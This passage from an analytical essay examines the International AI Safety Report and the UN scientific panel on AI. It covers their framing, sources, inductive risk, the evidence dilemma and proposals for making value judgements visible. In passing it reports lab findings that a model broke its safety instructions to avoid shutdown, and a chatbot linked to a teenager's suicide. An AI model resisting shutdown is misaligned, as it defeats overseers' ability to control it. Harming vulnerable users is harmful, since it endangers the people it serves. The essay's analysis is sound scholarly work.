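The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does assess one ban. It writes that banning all access to generative AI for minors "would conflict with beneficial educational and healthcare AI applications" and would not protect adults. The Panel evidently thinks its mandate allows it to describe a policy's drawbacks. It reports that AI toys may harm small children's emotional development, but the remedies it goes on to call promising are transparency, accountability and human rights assessments. It could also have described the case for and against banning these toys, and an honest assessment could conclude that nobody should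 sell them.

The Safety Report's summary treats the speed of AI progress mostly as something to forecast. Bengio and colleagues write that progress up to 2030 could slow down, and give shortages of data or energy as examples. They don't list a government decision to slow it down, so the pace of AI comes across as somewhat outside human control. Yet they end their introduction by stating that decisions by developers, governments, communities and individuals will shape AI's course.

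Bengio was blunter in Geneva that July, when he said that commercial and geopolitical interests "are largely dictating the speed and direction" of AI, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*. If that is true, somebody could choose a different speed. Slowing down might still be a bad idea, because it could delay new medicines or give the lead to a country that refused to slow down.

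Silence about public ownership is harder to judge. If a report doesn't discuss who should own AI, a party that wants a state computing centre can argue for it as before. But if a report lists ways to give more countries access to AI and omits public ownership, readers may assume the list is complete. The Panel's report is closer to the second case, because it lists ways to widen access and says about ownership only that investment in infrastructure "need not be entirely public".

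The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group in Southeast Asia, objects that the Panel compares states with one another and so hides the companies that own AI. It argues that a call centre worker in Manila has a lot in common with a laid-off customer service agent in London. The criticism has some merit, because an American worker who knows that most of the largest clusters' computing power is in the United States still doesn't know who profits from it.

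But the Panel's list of subjects that may deserve deeper study does include who owns the chips, data centres and models and who "captures the surplus". The Panel goes much further on farming, writing without a source that agricultural AI systems are most sustainable "when treated as shared public infrastructure". So neither its mandate nor a lack of evidence stops the Panel from discussing public provision. Perhaps the idea seems ordinary in farming because many governments already run weather services and advise farmers.

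Outside agriculture, public institutions have helped develop language models. Apertus, the first language model in the Safety Report's table of examples, comes from Swiss public universities, and the Panel calls BLOOM, which researchers trained on a French public supercomputer, a landmark. Either body could compare the cost and quality of such models with those of private ones.

### Questions outside the frame

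Every report leaves out more than it includes, so a critic can always find something missing. An omission is more serious when people are already arguing about the subject, research on it exists, and the authors don't tell readers that they set it aside.

The work of people who label training data comes close to meeting all three conditions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treats the subject as a gap in the evidence, but both the Panel and Bengio and colleagues cite research on it. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 study by James Muldoon and others that sorts AI data work into types. The Panel cites a 2024 article by Salvador Regilme with "Labor Exploitation" in its title, but cites it on environmental and socioeconomic effects and on poorer countries' dependence on foreign software.

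The Panel doesn't discuss data labellers' pay and conditions, and its framing explains this better than the state of the evidence does. The Panel treats labelled data as a scarce input, so a person who labels violent images all day appears only as a source of supply. This omission hides a choice more thoroughly than the military exclusion does, because the Panel doesn't tell readers that anything is missing.

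The larger question is whether anyone should build or use a given system at all. The Safety Report covers what AI can do, then what could go wrong, then how to manage the risks. Its summary warns that failures can "erode trust and impede adoption", which treats adoption as something to protect. In a foreword, the British minister Kanishka Narayan likewise hopes that shared understanding will build trust and "enable adoption". This framing, like the Panel's diagram that lists resistance as a barrier, leaves little room for people who don't want a system.

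AI investment is another example. The Panel prints the cloud companies' planned spending of $770 billion next to a chart of leading AI companies' revenue, about $73 billion a year, and reads the revenue as a sign of strong demand. Fudan University looks at the gap between investment and revenue and asks what would happen if markets lost confidence. The gap is smaller than it looks, since cloud companies also earn money from AI in other ways, but a finance ministry would probably still want to know who would bear the losses.

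### What counts as evidence

The Panel opens its review of the evidence with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 hard questions, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. Benchmarks are quick to run, their results can be compared, and anyone with access to a model can repeat them. Laboratory tests can go further, for instance by showing that a model will break its safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Neither method shows what happens when a tired nurse uses the model in a clinic with a bad internet connection. The Panel recognises this and notes that clinically validated tools can fail when developers ignore local infrastructure.

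For some harms, the best early evidence is a person's account. The Panel uses a mother's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee to describe the suicide of her 14-year-old son after a chatbot had drawn him into an intense fantasy, a case no benchmark would have revealed. Her testimony cannot show how often such things happen, so the Panel also cites studies that found harmful responses in 9 per cent of interactions.

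The Panel discusses lawsuits over chatbots and the Romanian court that annulled a presidential election, but none of its 386 references is a court judgment or legal filing. It relies on news agencies and campaign groups for these cases. This may be partly because many of the lawsuits are recent and the parties still dispute the facts. A panel of scientists may also not think to look in court files.

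The Panel also uses political argument as evidence. To support its statement that concentrated computing power creates a risk of authoritarianism, it cites an article on "technofascism" by Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher who sits on the Panel, and *Technofeudalism*, a book by the former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis. Such works can be perceptive, but they support a claim in a different way from a randomised trial, and readers cannot see that difference from the bracketed citation numbers in the text.

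### Who wrote the sources

Nobody seems to have published a systematic analysis of either report's references, so this paragraph relies on a rough count. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk on every source that an AI company published or whose authors mostly work for one. Of the first 153 references, which belong to the chapter on what AI is and can do, 58 (38 per cent) have an asterisk. More than half of those 58 are among the first 40 references, where a table of current models cites the developers' own papers. Among the other 113, the share is 24 per cent. It is probably lower still in chapters on subjects such as jobs, which companies study less.

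The asterisks aren't fully reliable. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper by mostly Google researchers that introduced the design behind today's language models, has no asterisk, while Octo, a robot model built largely at Berkeley and Stanford, does. Still, readers get some warning from the asterisks, and the Panel has no similar system.

A sample of every tenth entry in the Panel's reference list contains 38 entries. Of these, 21 are academic research, seven come from governments, international bodies or the Safety Report, seven come from non-profit groups, standards bodies or the news, and three come from companies. Another sample could easily differ by several entries. The Panel also cites at least 17 works by its own members, which is normal for a group of leading researchers. It cites the Safety Report or one of its updates in eight places, so when the two reports agree, the Panel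 is sometimes repeating the Safety Report.

Companies supply only a small part of the list, but they are the sources for some striking claims. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75 per cent of their new code, citing a blog post by Google's chief executive about a Google event. Its sources for what Mythos found are Anthropic, which made the model, and Mozilla, which used it to repair its browser.

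One of the Panel's examples uses technology from a member's employer. The Panel reports that an AI assistant in a national health app was 93 per cent accurate at the first assessment of patients, against 85 per cent for a "comparable foreign solution". It names neither product, but it cites a trade magazine article whose web address identifies the assistant as SberHealth's, running on GigaChat. GigaChat belongs to Sberbank, which employs Panel member Andrei Neznamov. Nothing suggests that Neznamov wrote the passage, and any colleague could have added it in good faith. But readers would have to read the web address closely and then look up the members' jobs to notice the connection.

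Other references are wrong or don't match the claims they are cited for. Two entries on African languages give different authors and titles for the same web address, so at least one must be wrong. The Panel cites a 2017 study of One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave pupils ordinary laptops, as evidence of gains from well-designed AI tools in schools. It also cites a 2019 review of the politics of digital farming, published three years before ChatGPT, for the claim that AI built for a single task is easier to govern in high-stakes fields than general-purpose AI. That claim may well be true, and a health ministry could base a large purchase on it.

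## Can value judgements be kept out, or at least kept visible?

Once a report covers a subject, its authors still have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to state a finding. Some philosophers of science argue that this decision requires judging how bad a mistake would be. If they are right, experts make value judgements when they state findings, even before anyone asks them for a recommendation.

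### How sure is sure enough?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the argument its best-known form. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is good enough. How good it has to be depends on what happens if the scientist is wrong. Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be faulty. Inspectors should want far more certainty before passing the drug, because a mistake could kill someone. Philosophers now call this problem inductive risk.

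Statisticians make a value judgement whenever they choose a significance level. At the common level of 5 per cent, about one in 20 tests of a harmless substance will make it look harmful by chance. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms, but with the same data it also misses more real dangers. Rudner wondered what chance of an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project's scientists had been willing to accept before they set off the first atomic bomb, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question that way.

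Heather Douglas, an American philosopher, revived the argument in 2000 with the example of dioxins, a group of toxic industrial by-products. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) summarises her case before arguing against it. If scientists wrongly conclude that dioxins are highly carcinogenic, regulators will shut down useful industries needlessly, but if they wrongly conclude that dioxins are safe, the public will remain exposed to a poison. The scientists also have to choose between a model in which small doses are harmless and one in which the risk is proportional to the dose. Suppose 20 per cent of rats develop tumours at a dose 100 times higher than people receive. The proportional model predicts 2,000 cases per million people, while the other may predict none. Testing enough rats at the human dose to find out which is right would be prohibitively expensive.

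A simple formula shows how the cost of mistakes determines the evidence a decision needs. Suppose a government has to decide whether to block the publication of an AI model that might cause a wave of serious fraud. Blocking a harmless model would be a false alarm and would cost the firms and researchers who wanted it an amount F. Allowing a harmful one would be a missed danger and would cost an amount M, which is the damage that blocking would have prevented, less the cost of blocking. If p is the probability that the model is harmful, the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × F and the expected cost of allowing publication is p × M. Blocking is better when

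p > F / (F + M)

The table applies this to two governments that both accept an expert finding of 20 per cent.

| | Government A | Government B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm (F) | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of a missed danger (M) | 9 | 1 |
| Threshold for blocking | 10% | 50% |
| Expected cost of blocking at 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected cost of allowing at 20% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Decision | Block | Allow |

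Both governments understand the science. But by telling them only that the model was "dangerous" or "safe", the experts would in effect have sided with one against the other.

The formula assumes that blocking works and that a government can measure both kinds of loss on one scale. Someone who thinks the state should not decide what software people run would reject the calculation. M also mixes facts with values, since it depends on how many people lose their savings and on how much those losses should count against everyone else's gains.

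### Leaving the threshold to governments

Given the formula, an obvious way to keep values out is for the experts to report the 20 per cent and stop there. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey suggested this in 1956, and Betz develops it into a general defence of value-free science. Betz argues on democratic grounds that elected institutions should set a society's goals, and that they cannot do so if a handful of experts have already built their own goals into the facts.

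Betz thinks that Rudner's argument works only if scientists have to give plain answers, such as "dioxins cause cancer" or "dioxins do not cause cancer", and that they don't have to. They can run both dose models and report a range of zero to 2,000 cases per million. When they cannot estimate a probability, they can say that something is possible or plausible. They can also make a finding conditional, for example by stating what follows if one accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. A policymaker can then apply their own or their party's attitude to risk.

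Betz cites the IPCC as an example of this approach. Under its guidance, authors who cannot agree on a probability should give a range, or an order of magnitude if they cannot agree on a range either.

Another argument for keeping the experts' own thresholds out of international reports is that governments fear different things. A doctor can ask a patient what they fear most and adapt the advice, but a report written for every government cannot be adapted to each one. *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, which uses research on neonicotinoid insecticides as its case, treats inductive risk as a question about what scientists owe their audience. It concludes that the argument from inductive risk does not apply to public communication, and that moral and political values should stay out of it. The Safety Report and the Preliminary Report are both public in this sense, and no choice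 of F and M could suit both Government A and Government B.

Betz's method can make a report less useful, though, because hedged statements are safer but claim less. If the experts replace their 20 per cent with a range of 5 to 30 per cent, Government B still knows that the risk is below its threshold of 50 per cent. But Government A's threshold of 10 per cent now falls inside the range, so it can no longer tell from the report whether to act. The experts could narrow the range to help Government A, but they would then be more likely to be wrong, and they would have to decide whether the greater chance of error was acceptable.

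### Judgements inside the probability

Rudner anticipated the suggestion that scientists should report only probabilities. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 20 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20 per cent, and must have decided that the evidence for this was strong enough. Douglas wrote in 2009 that every statement of uncertainty has an uncertainty of its own. Ignoring that further uncertainty means judging that an error in the statement would not matter much, which she considered a moral judgement.

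Betz replies that scientists can weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. For example, accepting that a number lies somewhere between zero and 2,000 requires no moral theory. This seems right about very cautious statements, but governments rarely commission an assessment to read those. Experts have to make choices about models, categories and words to write anything more precise.

To estimate how much fraud a published AI model would cause, researchers have to assume what criminals would do without it. If most would use another model, publication adds little. Bengio and colleagues call the extra risk from a release, compared with what existing technology already makes possible, "marginal risk", and they warn that small increases can add up. If each of ten releases raises fraud by 3 per cent, no single increase looks alarming, but together they raise it by 34 per cent. A developer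 who wants to publish an eleventh model will prefer to measure from today's level, and a bank will prefer to measure from the level before the first release, though both baselines are factually sound.

The choice of categories can change a result in a similar way. A researcher who defines serious fraud as a loss of more than $10,000 will count mostly victims with substantial savings. Defining it as a loss of more than a month's income brings in many poorer households. The second definition could produce a much higher number from the same police records, just as using different prices for a life produced very different figures in the IPCC's 1995 report.

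The wording of a finding may be the least visible choice. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Suppose a trial finds that novices with an AI model complete 10 percentage points more of a laboratory task than novices without one, with a margin of error from 5 points fewer to 25 points more. An author could truthfully write either that the trial found no significant effect or that it could not rule out a large one. The first wording puts the burden of proof on people who fear the model, and the second on people who want to release it. The choice therefore depends on which mistake the author would rather avoid.

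*The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* makes a related criticism of Betz's main example. It argues that the IPCC still has to translate its claims and that the argument from inductive risk still applies to its work. In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, so a minister who would act only at 80 per cent or above cannot tell from that word whether to act.

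Experts make hundreds of such choices, too many to list in a readable report, but most don't affect any decision. If another fraud model lowers the estimate from 20 to 15 per cent, Government A still blocks publication and Government B still allows it. If the other model gives 5 per cent, Government A allows publication too. Betz recommends varying the methods to see how much the results change. This suggests that a summary should include any choice that could move the result across a threshold some government might reasonably hold. Someone would still have to judge which thresholds are reasonable, but this test would identify the value judgements that matter most.

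### Relevant, neutral and not prescriptive

The IPCC has described its reports as relevant to policy, neutral about it and never prescriptive. The philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown consider the claim to neutrality extremely misleading. They think misunderstandings of it have damaged the IPCC's work and image.

Calling an assessment policy-relevant, non-prescriptive and neutral makes three separate claims. Suppose a report states that publishing a model has a 20 per cent chance of causing a wave of fraud. That finding is relevant because governments can use it. It is non-prescriptive because a government can accept it and still let the developer publish. But it is hardly neutral in its effects, because it gives people who want licensing a new argument. A finding that left every policy as attractive as before would be useless to a minister. "Neutral" is therefore defensible only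 if it means that the authors did not choose their evidence or wording to favour one side.

Bengio and colleagues state that they make no specific policy recommendations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI claims a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate". It also calls its analysis balanced, which it defines as evaluating data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". But how much bias is undue depends partly on whether too much optimism or too much pessimism is the worse error, so applying the definition still requires a value judgement.

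The Panel does not always keep to its rule against prescribing either. It writes that AI agents are a step change that "demands action", and it calls a UN-based platform one promising option for a permanent dialogue between developers, governments and scientists. That may be a good idea, but a UN body that recommends a larger role for the UN should at least explain the drawbacks of the alternatives. The American officials who feared that reports would lead to UN programmes could cite this passage as evidence.

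In *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy*, Brown and Havstad relate the difficulty to a trade-off between authority and autonomy. The more scientists want the public to act on their conclusions, the stronger the public's claim to ask how they reached them, so scientists who want to be left alone can weaken that claim by seeking less influence. The UN Panel wants to supply the evidence governments act on and to work without their interference. It can probably have much of both, but only if it shows readers more of its reasoning than ordinary researchers would have to.

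### The evidence dilemma

The threshold calculation assumed that a government had to decide at once, but often it can wait for better evidence. Both AI reports call the resulting problem an evidence dilemma, though they describe it slightly differently.

Bengio and colleagues warn in the Safety Report that governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work or even do harm, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that policymakers need evidence to make decisions but that "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late". The Panel acknowledges that those who act now do so with insufficient scientific grounding, but its statement of the dilemma, repeated on the report's web page, does not mention the harm a mistaken law could do. In terms of the formula, the Safety Report names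 both F and M, and the Panel names mainly M. Someone who read only the Panel's version would be more inclined to act early.

Neither report estimates how much would be lost either way, so the dilemma sounds more absolute than it is. The table shows what Government A, which loses 1 from a false alarm and 9 from a missed danger, can expect to lose under four policies. It assumes that the model is currently estimated to have a 20 per cent chance of being harmful, and that a year of research would settle the question.

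| Policy | Cost if the model is harmless (80%) | Cost if it is harmful (20%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block it for good | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Allow it, then act if the research finds danger; a third of the damage happens first | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| The same, but two-thirds of the damage happens first | 0 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Hold it back for a year while the research goes on | 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 |

Waiting is reckless unless the damage builds up slowly. Published weights call for particular caution because nobody can recall them, so most of the eventual damage may follow from the first day. The temporary hold has the lowest expected loss here. If publication is irreversible, even Government B would expect to lose slightly less by holding the model back temporarily (0.16) than by publishing it (0.2), although it would never block the model permanently at these odds.

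The result depends heavily on assuming that the research will settle the question and that the government will then lift the hold. Officials may instead ask for another year. The Safety Report's concern about entrenching bad rules applies here.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell examine the opposite error in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, especially those that are new or hard to measure. They note that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. A company that asks for proof before any new rule is demanding strong evidence for acting without requiring any for inaction, even though allowing publication, for example, is also a decision with consequences.

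AI companies are even better placed to use this tactic because they control much of the evidence. A developer can complain that the evidence is thin while withholding some of it. Outsiders cannot easily produce their own because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues.

Casper and his colleagues conclude that the first task of regulation should be to produce evidence. They list 15 ways to do so, such as registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, and find that seven jurisdictions, including the United States, China and the European Union, could do more. Casper was also in the writing group of the 2026 Safety Report, which notes that several governments have begun to introduce such measures. These measures are attractive because, if a model turns out to be harmless, reporting its incidents will only have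 wasted some of the developer's staff time, whereas a ban would have destroyed a product.

Their history is somewhat selective, because it consists of cases in which the alarm was justified. In 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on products containing saccharin, an artificial sweetener that had caused tumours in rats. It dropped the requirement in 2000, after scientists concluded that the mechanism behind the tumours did not apply to people. Rules that produce evidence also involve value judgements. If a law makes companies report security breaches but not the pay of the people who label their data, officials will soon know much more about breaches than about pay.

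### Ways to show the judgements

If experts can't keep every value judgement out of a report, the next best thing is to let readers see the important ones. Rudner similarly thought in 1953 that objectivity required scientists to become precise about the value judgements they were making and might have made. Several designs could help the AI bodies make such judgements visible, and they differ mainly in who gets to point them out.

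#### Signed dissents

Judges on many courts publish their disagreements under their own names. The UN Panel could let its members do the same instead of printing a notice that no member has to endorse every point. A dissenter has to give reasons, so readers could tell whether a member doubted the evidence or accepted it and weighed the consequences differently. Names would also help readers judge motives. If a Meta employee dissented from a warning about published model weights, readers could consider both the employee's knowledge and Meta's interests. This would be cheap, and the Panel could probably start without asking the General Assembly.

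The main drawback of signed dissents is that a single one can get as much attention as the view of the other 39 members. Companies and governments would quote whichever suited them. Members from countries that punish dissent might also keep quiet, and readers could mistake their silence for agreement. Dissents also won't reveal a value judgement that all 40 members share without noticing.

#### Several policy paths

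Ottmar Edenhofer, who had co-chaired the disputed IPCC report of 2014, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch proposed in 2015 that assessments work like maps. Experts would describe several policy routes, state the goals and values behind each, and trace its consequences, including unwelcome ones. Politicians and the public could reconsider a goal after seeing what it would take to reach it. Bengio made a similar suggestion in New Delhi, that scientists could set out several reasonable policies without choosing among them.

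Mapping the policy options takes a lot of work. Three policies, three forecasts of AI progress and two ways of weighing the results make 18 combinations, and an annual report has room for only a few. Somebody must choose which to include. In the IPCC's scenarios, an assumption inside the models, such as large-scale carbon removal, can shape every policy route. Havstad and Brown object to the mapping proposal for a related reason. They think scientists make too many value-laden decisions along the way to present them all to policymakers as options.

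#### Approval by governments

Line-by-line approval makes officials with different priorities search a summary together for hidden judgements. In 1995 they found one that economists had regarded as an ordinary part of their method. Bommasani (2025) notes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that scientists keep a veto over changes that misrepresent the science, and that governments do not expect to reopen an approved summary in later negotiations. But delegates may drop a judgement they can't agree on, as happened with the income groups in Berlin. The method would also be hard to use for AI at present, since a single participating government can hold up a sentence and the United States rejects global governance of AI altogether.

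While governments were still negotiating, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a faster version in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. An expert committee of 15 to 20 people would write the annual report and include "all credible positions". A council of 40 elected member states would then review it. Any member could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 members. Industry and civil society would each have an advisory council that could add footnotes by unanimous agreement.

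Morse and colleagues chose two-thirds because they thought a yearly report on a fast-moving subject could not wait for consensus. They compare the footnotes to the reservations that states attach to treaties. The advantage over the IPCC's method is that no single government can remove an awkward passage, but a government can still object in a footnote where readers will see it.

The weak point of the Oxford proposal is that 27 governments can vote to overrule the expert committee, and nothing in the procedure confines them to questions of value. They could rewrite an estimate of fraud as easily as a phrase about acceptable risk. The IPCC's authors can at least veto a change that contradicts the evidence, and the same protection would make the Oxford proposal much safer. Morse and colleagues wanted the panel's work to be "objective and technocratic rather than political or value-laden", which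 is hard to reconcile with giving states the power to amend it. The General Assembly created the UN Panel without a comparable council of governments.

#### Asking more researchers, or asking the public

Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who also helped write the Safety Report, proposes three pilots at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024: a standing working group, a special track for papers about areas of agreement and disagreement, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. Surveys would show the spread of opinion far better than the phrase "some experts", and repeating them would show whether the debates had changed anyone's mind.

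Bommasani wants to begin with technical questions, such as which tests of AI models deserve trust, but at least one of these questions soon involves values. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report safety tests on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Researchers can study whether computing power is a good guide to risk, but they cannot settle by expertise how much risk justifies the burden of reporting. Bommasani accepts that such burdens are beyond science. Many people at NeurIPS also work for AI companies, and the conference depends on the industry for much of its funding.

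A survey could separate facts from values by asking each researcher how likely publishing a particular model is to cause a wave of serious fraud, and how likely that would have to be before they would block publication. If two researchers both answer 20 per cent to the first question but 10 and 50 per cent to the second, more research on fraud will not settle their disagreement about how much risk is acceptable. The UN Panel could ask its members the same questions and publish the answers anonymously.

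Any citizen can answer the second question, and AI researchers have no special right to answer it for everyone else. Citizens' panels are a way to ask the public. Organisers choose members by lot to reflect the population, and the members question experts and campaigners and discuss the issue before they vote. Ireland used an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair to consider its abortion law before the 2018 referendum. For an AI assessment, scientists could first estimate how many fraud victims and small firms would be affected, and a panel could then judge how society should weigh one group against the other.

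Citizens' panels are slow and expensive, and whoever writes the briefing papers can steer them. They also work best within one country, where a parliament can take up the results and voters can reject them. A Global Assembly of 100 people met online before the 2021 climate summit, but a group that size can hardly settle how Nepal and the United States should each weigh the risks of AI. Countries would do better to hold their own panels on the same international findings. The results would probably differ, and publishing them side by side in one report would show governments that the evidence is consistent with more than one answer.

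### One finding, written in three ways

The Safety Report's section on downloadable models shows what these designs could change. Bengio and colleagues write that the benefits of publishing weights may outweigh the added risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous", depending on decision-makers' risk tolerance. Whoever decides that a model fits that description has already applied a risk threshold, although the passage appears to leave the threshold to governments. Later, they write that developers who want to avoid catastrophic harm "should not release models without evaluating risks". Although this is a conditional finding, it is close to a recommendation, because nobody is against avoiding catastrophes and the sentence doesn't mention what the tests would cost a small developer.

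The table rewrites the finding under three of the designs. The members, states and votes are imaginary.

| Design | How the finding might read |
|---|---|
| Signed dissent | Publishing weights helps researchers and small firms, but it makes safeguards easier to remove and nobody can undo it. Developers who want to avoid severe misuse should test a model first. *Dissent by two members: We accept this evidence. We would not ask small developers to pay for such tests until similar models have caused serious harm, because we put more weight on keeping the field open to them.* |
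| Policy paths | Publishing weights helps researchers and small firms, but it makes safeguards easier to remove and nobody can undo it. A government that cares most about preventing rare disasters could require outside tests; some useful models would come late or never. One that cares most about access could allow publication and pay for better defences at banks and hospitals; more attacks would succeed until those were ready. One that cares most about compensating victims could make developers liable; courts would struggle when someone else had modified the model. |
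| Amendment by two-thirds | Publishing weights helps researchers and small firms, but it makes safeguards easier to remove and nobody can undo it. Countries without leading AI companies have a particular interest in access to published models. *Second sentence added by 29 votes to 11. Footnote by one state: The danger of severe misuse outweighs this interest.* |

The evidence is the same in all three versions. A minister who reads the dissent learns that two experts who accept the evidence still disagree with the advice, and why, but not what else a government could do. The amended version shows how states are divided and lets poorer countries put their interest into the text. But if a newspaper quotes the added sentence without the note about the vote, readers will take it for a scientific finding.

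The policy paths are the most informative part for the minister, because each option comes with a reason for and against choosing it. They also give the authors the most power, since a minister who wants to publish models through a public agency, or to stop developing them, will not find that option in the table. A good remedy would be to let any member who thought the authors had left out a reasonable path add it in a signed dissent, with an argument for it.

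## Does expert consensus close political argument or start it?

The political effect of an assessment depends on what people do with it after publication. If assessments depoliticize AI risk, debate would narrow to technical remedies, such as better tests of new models, and fewer kinds of people would take part. If assessments enable political argument, people who had little say before would use the findings to make competing demands.

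Supporters of the IPCC have sometimes hoped for less political conflict. Hoppe and Rödder quote Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and politics, on the expectation that shared knowledge would move hard problems towards "the low-conflict, strong-consensus end" of politics. They also quote a warning by Silke Beck and colleagues that consensus reports close down "the range of options open to negotiation". Both the supporters and these critics expected consensus to reduce conflict. Defenders of the AI panels mostly predict better-informed argument instead.

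Both predictions could come true at once, because more people could join the debate about AI while it covers fewer options. A demand made after a report may also not result from it. Many people wanted governments to regulate AI before either body existed, so judging a report's influence means checking whether people cite it and whether they had made the same demand earlier.

### Telling people that scientists agree

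Psychologists have tested one small part of this question, how people respond when they read that scientists agree. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ran an online experiment with 10,527 people. Some read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that people are causing climate change. Others also read that 88 per cent consider it a crisis, and a control group read neither message.

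The first message made people much better at judging how many climate scientists agree. Većkalov and colleagues put the effect at 0.47 standard deviations, which means about 68 per cent of people who read it would be more accurate than the average person who did not. If the message had no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent. Belief in climate change rose by about 0.1 standard deviations at most, or 54 per cent on the same measure. Worry also rose slightly, but the message had no direct effect on support for public action.

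This fits the gap in the linear model, since someone can accept that people are warming the planet and still oppose a fuel tax. But the effect on support may have been too small to detect. If half of a 0.1 standard deviation rise in belief carried over into support for action, support would rise by 0.05, about the margin of error in a study of this size. Earlier research in the United States had found that consensus messages do increase support for action.

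The message about a crisis had no effect beyond that of the first message. People may already have had a fairly accurate idea of how many scientists see a crisis, so there may have been less to correct. "Crisis" also combines a factual estimate with a value judgement, much as "dangerous" does. The result is therefore weak evidence that people do not adopt a value judgement just because experts share it.

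Both versions of the message worked better on groups that started with larger misperceptions, including people on the political right and people with little trust in climate scientists. Većkalov and colleagues call such messages non-polarizing, whereas Sarewitz might have expected them to harden opposition. But the participants read a short text on a screen with nobody there to dispute it, as a coal company or a rival party would quickly do in a real campaign.

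AI experts agree on much less, which limits what anyone could honestly tell the public. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* reports an experiment on climate change and genetically modified food that is more relevant here than most, because it tested a message of low consensus as well as high. Participants read that scientific consensus was high, that it was low, or nothing about it. For climate change, the two figures were 97 and 63 per cent. As the title indicates, people's beliefs shifted with how much they thought scientists agreed. Judging by Katja Grace's 2023 survey of AI researchers, a truthful message about AI and human extinction would give a figure closer to 63 per cent, or lower.

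*Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* (Myers, Maibach and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments with national samples of American adults. In one, people gave higher estimates of scientific agreement after reading a number than after reading a statement without one. This is a further reason for the Safety Report to give numbers where it now writes "some experts".

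Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a related fear, that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, they showed 10,800 people news headlines about catastrophe, about present harms such as bias, or about benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. This counts against the idea that warnings about misaligned agents crowd out other concerns, at least among ordinary readers. Parliaments and the UN Panel have limited time and pages, so covering one risk may still leave them less room for another.

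### After the IPCC's report on 1.5°C

Experiments like these cannot show how an assessment affects politics over several years. The best-studied recent case is the IPCC's special report of October 2018 on global warming of 1.5°C. Governments had asked for it in Paris in 2015, after small island states fought for that limit. *Taking science by surprise* (2020), by Jasmine Livingston and Markku Rummukainen, describes how the request caught researchers unprepared. Politicians had chosen the question before most scientists were ready to answer it, which is the reverse of the linear model.

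The IPCC reported that in scenarios with little or no overshoot of 1.5°C, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Newspapers turned the 2030 date into "12 years" to save the planet, a phrase Trump was still mocking in 2026.

Britain's response to the report looks a good deal like depoliticization. A week after it came out, ministers asked the Climate Change Committee, their official advisers, whether to tighten the national target, then an 80 per cent cut in emissions by 2050. The committee recommended net zero in May 2019. The House of Commons approved the change in June after about 90 minutes of debate and without a vote, although it would affect how nearly everyone in the country travels and heats their home.

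Political argument grew outside Parliament. In September 2019, Greta Thunberg submitted the 2018 report to a committee of the US Congress as her testimony. By then, millions of people were joining the school strikes she had started. Democrats in Congress cited the report in their resolution for a Green New Deal, which also called for guaranteed jobs. Extinction Rebellion, a British protest movement, demanded net zero by 2025 and a citizens' assembly to decide how to get there. Activists and governments used the same body of science to defend target dates 25 years apart.

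Some of these new participants used the report to close the question. Thunberg told the committee, "I want you to listen to the scientists", as though the scientists had settled what Congress should do. In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues, including Hulme, objected to the "12 years" slogan and said the IPCC should openly challenge the idea of a fixed deadline. So a report can bring many more people into politics and give them a reason to say there is nothing to discuss.

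The argument also returned in Britain. In March 2025 the leader of the Conservative Party, which had passed the 2050 net-zero target, called it impossible, and the party later promised to repeal the law behind it. Someone who looked only at the target's passage in June 2019 would have concluded that the experts had settled the matter.

It is hard to say how much of this the IPCC caused. Thunberg began her strike seven weeks before the report, during a very hot European summer, and Extinction Rebellion's founders were already organising. In a 2020 study, Charles Ogunbode and colleagues linked exposure to the report with a greater sense of threat and more concern about the climate, but worried people are also more likely to notice such a report. The British target is the clearest effect, because ministers named the report when they asked for advice, though they could have asked for the same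 advice without it.

### The AI reports in New Delhi and Geneva

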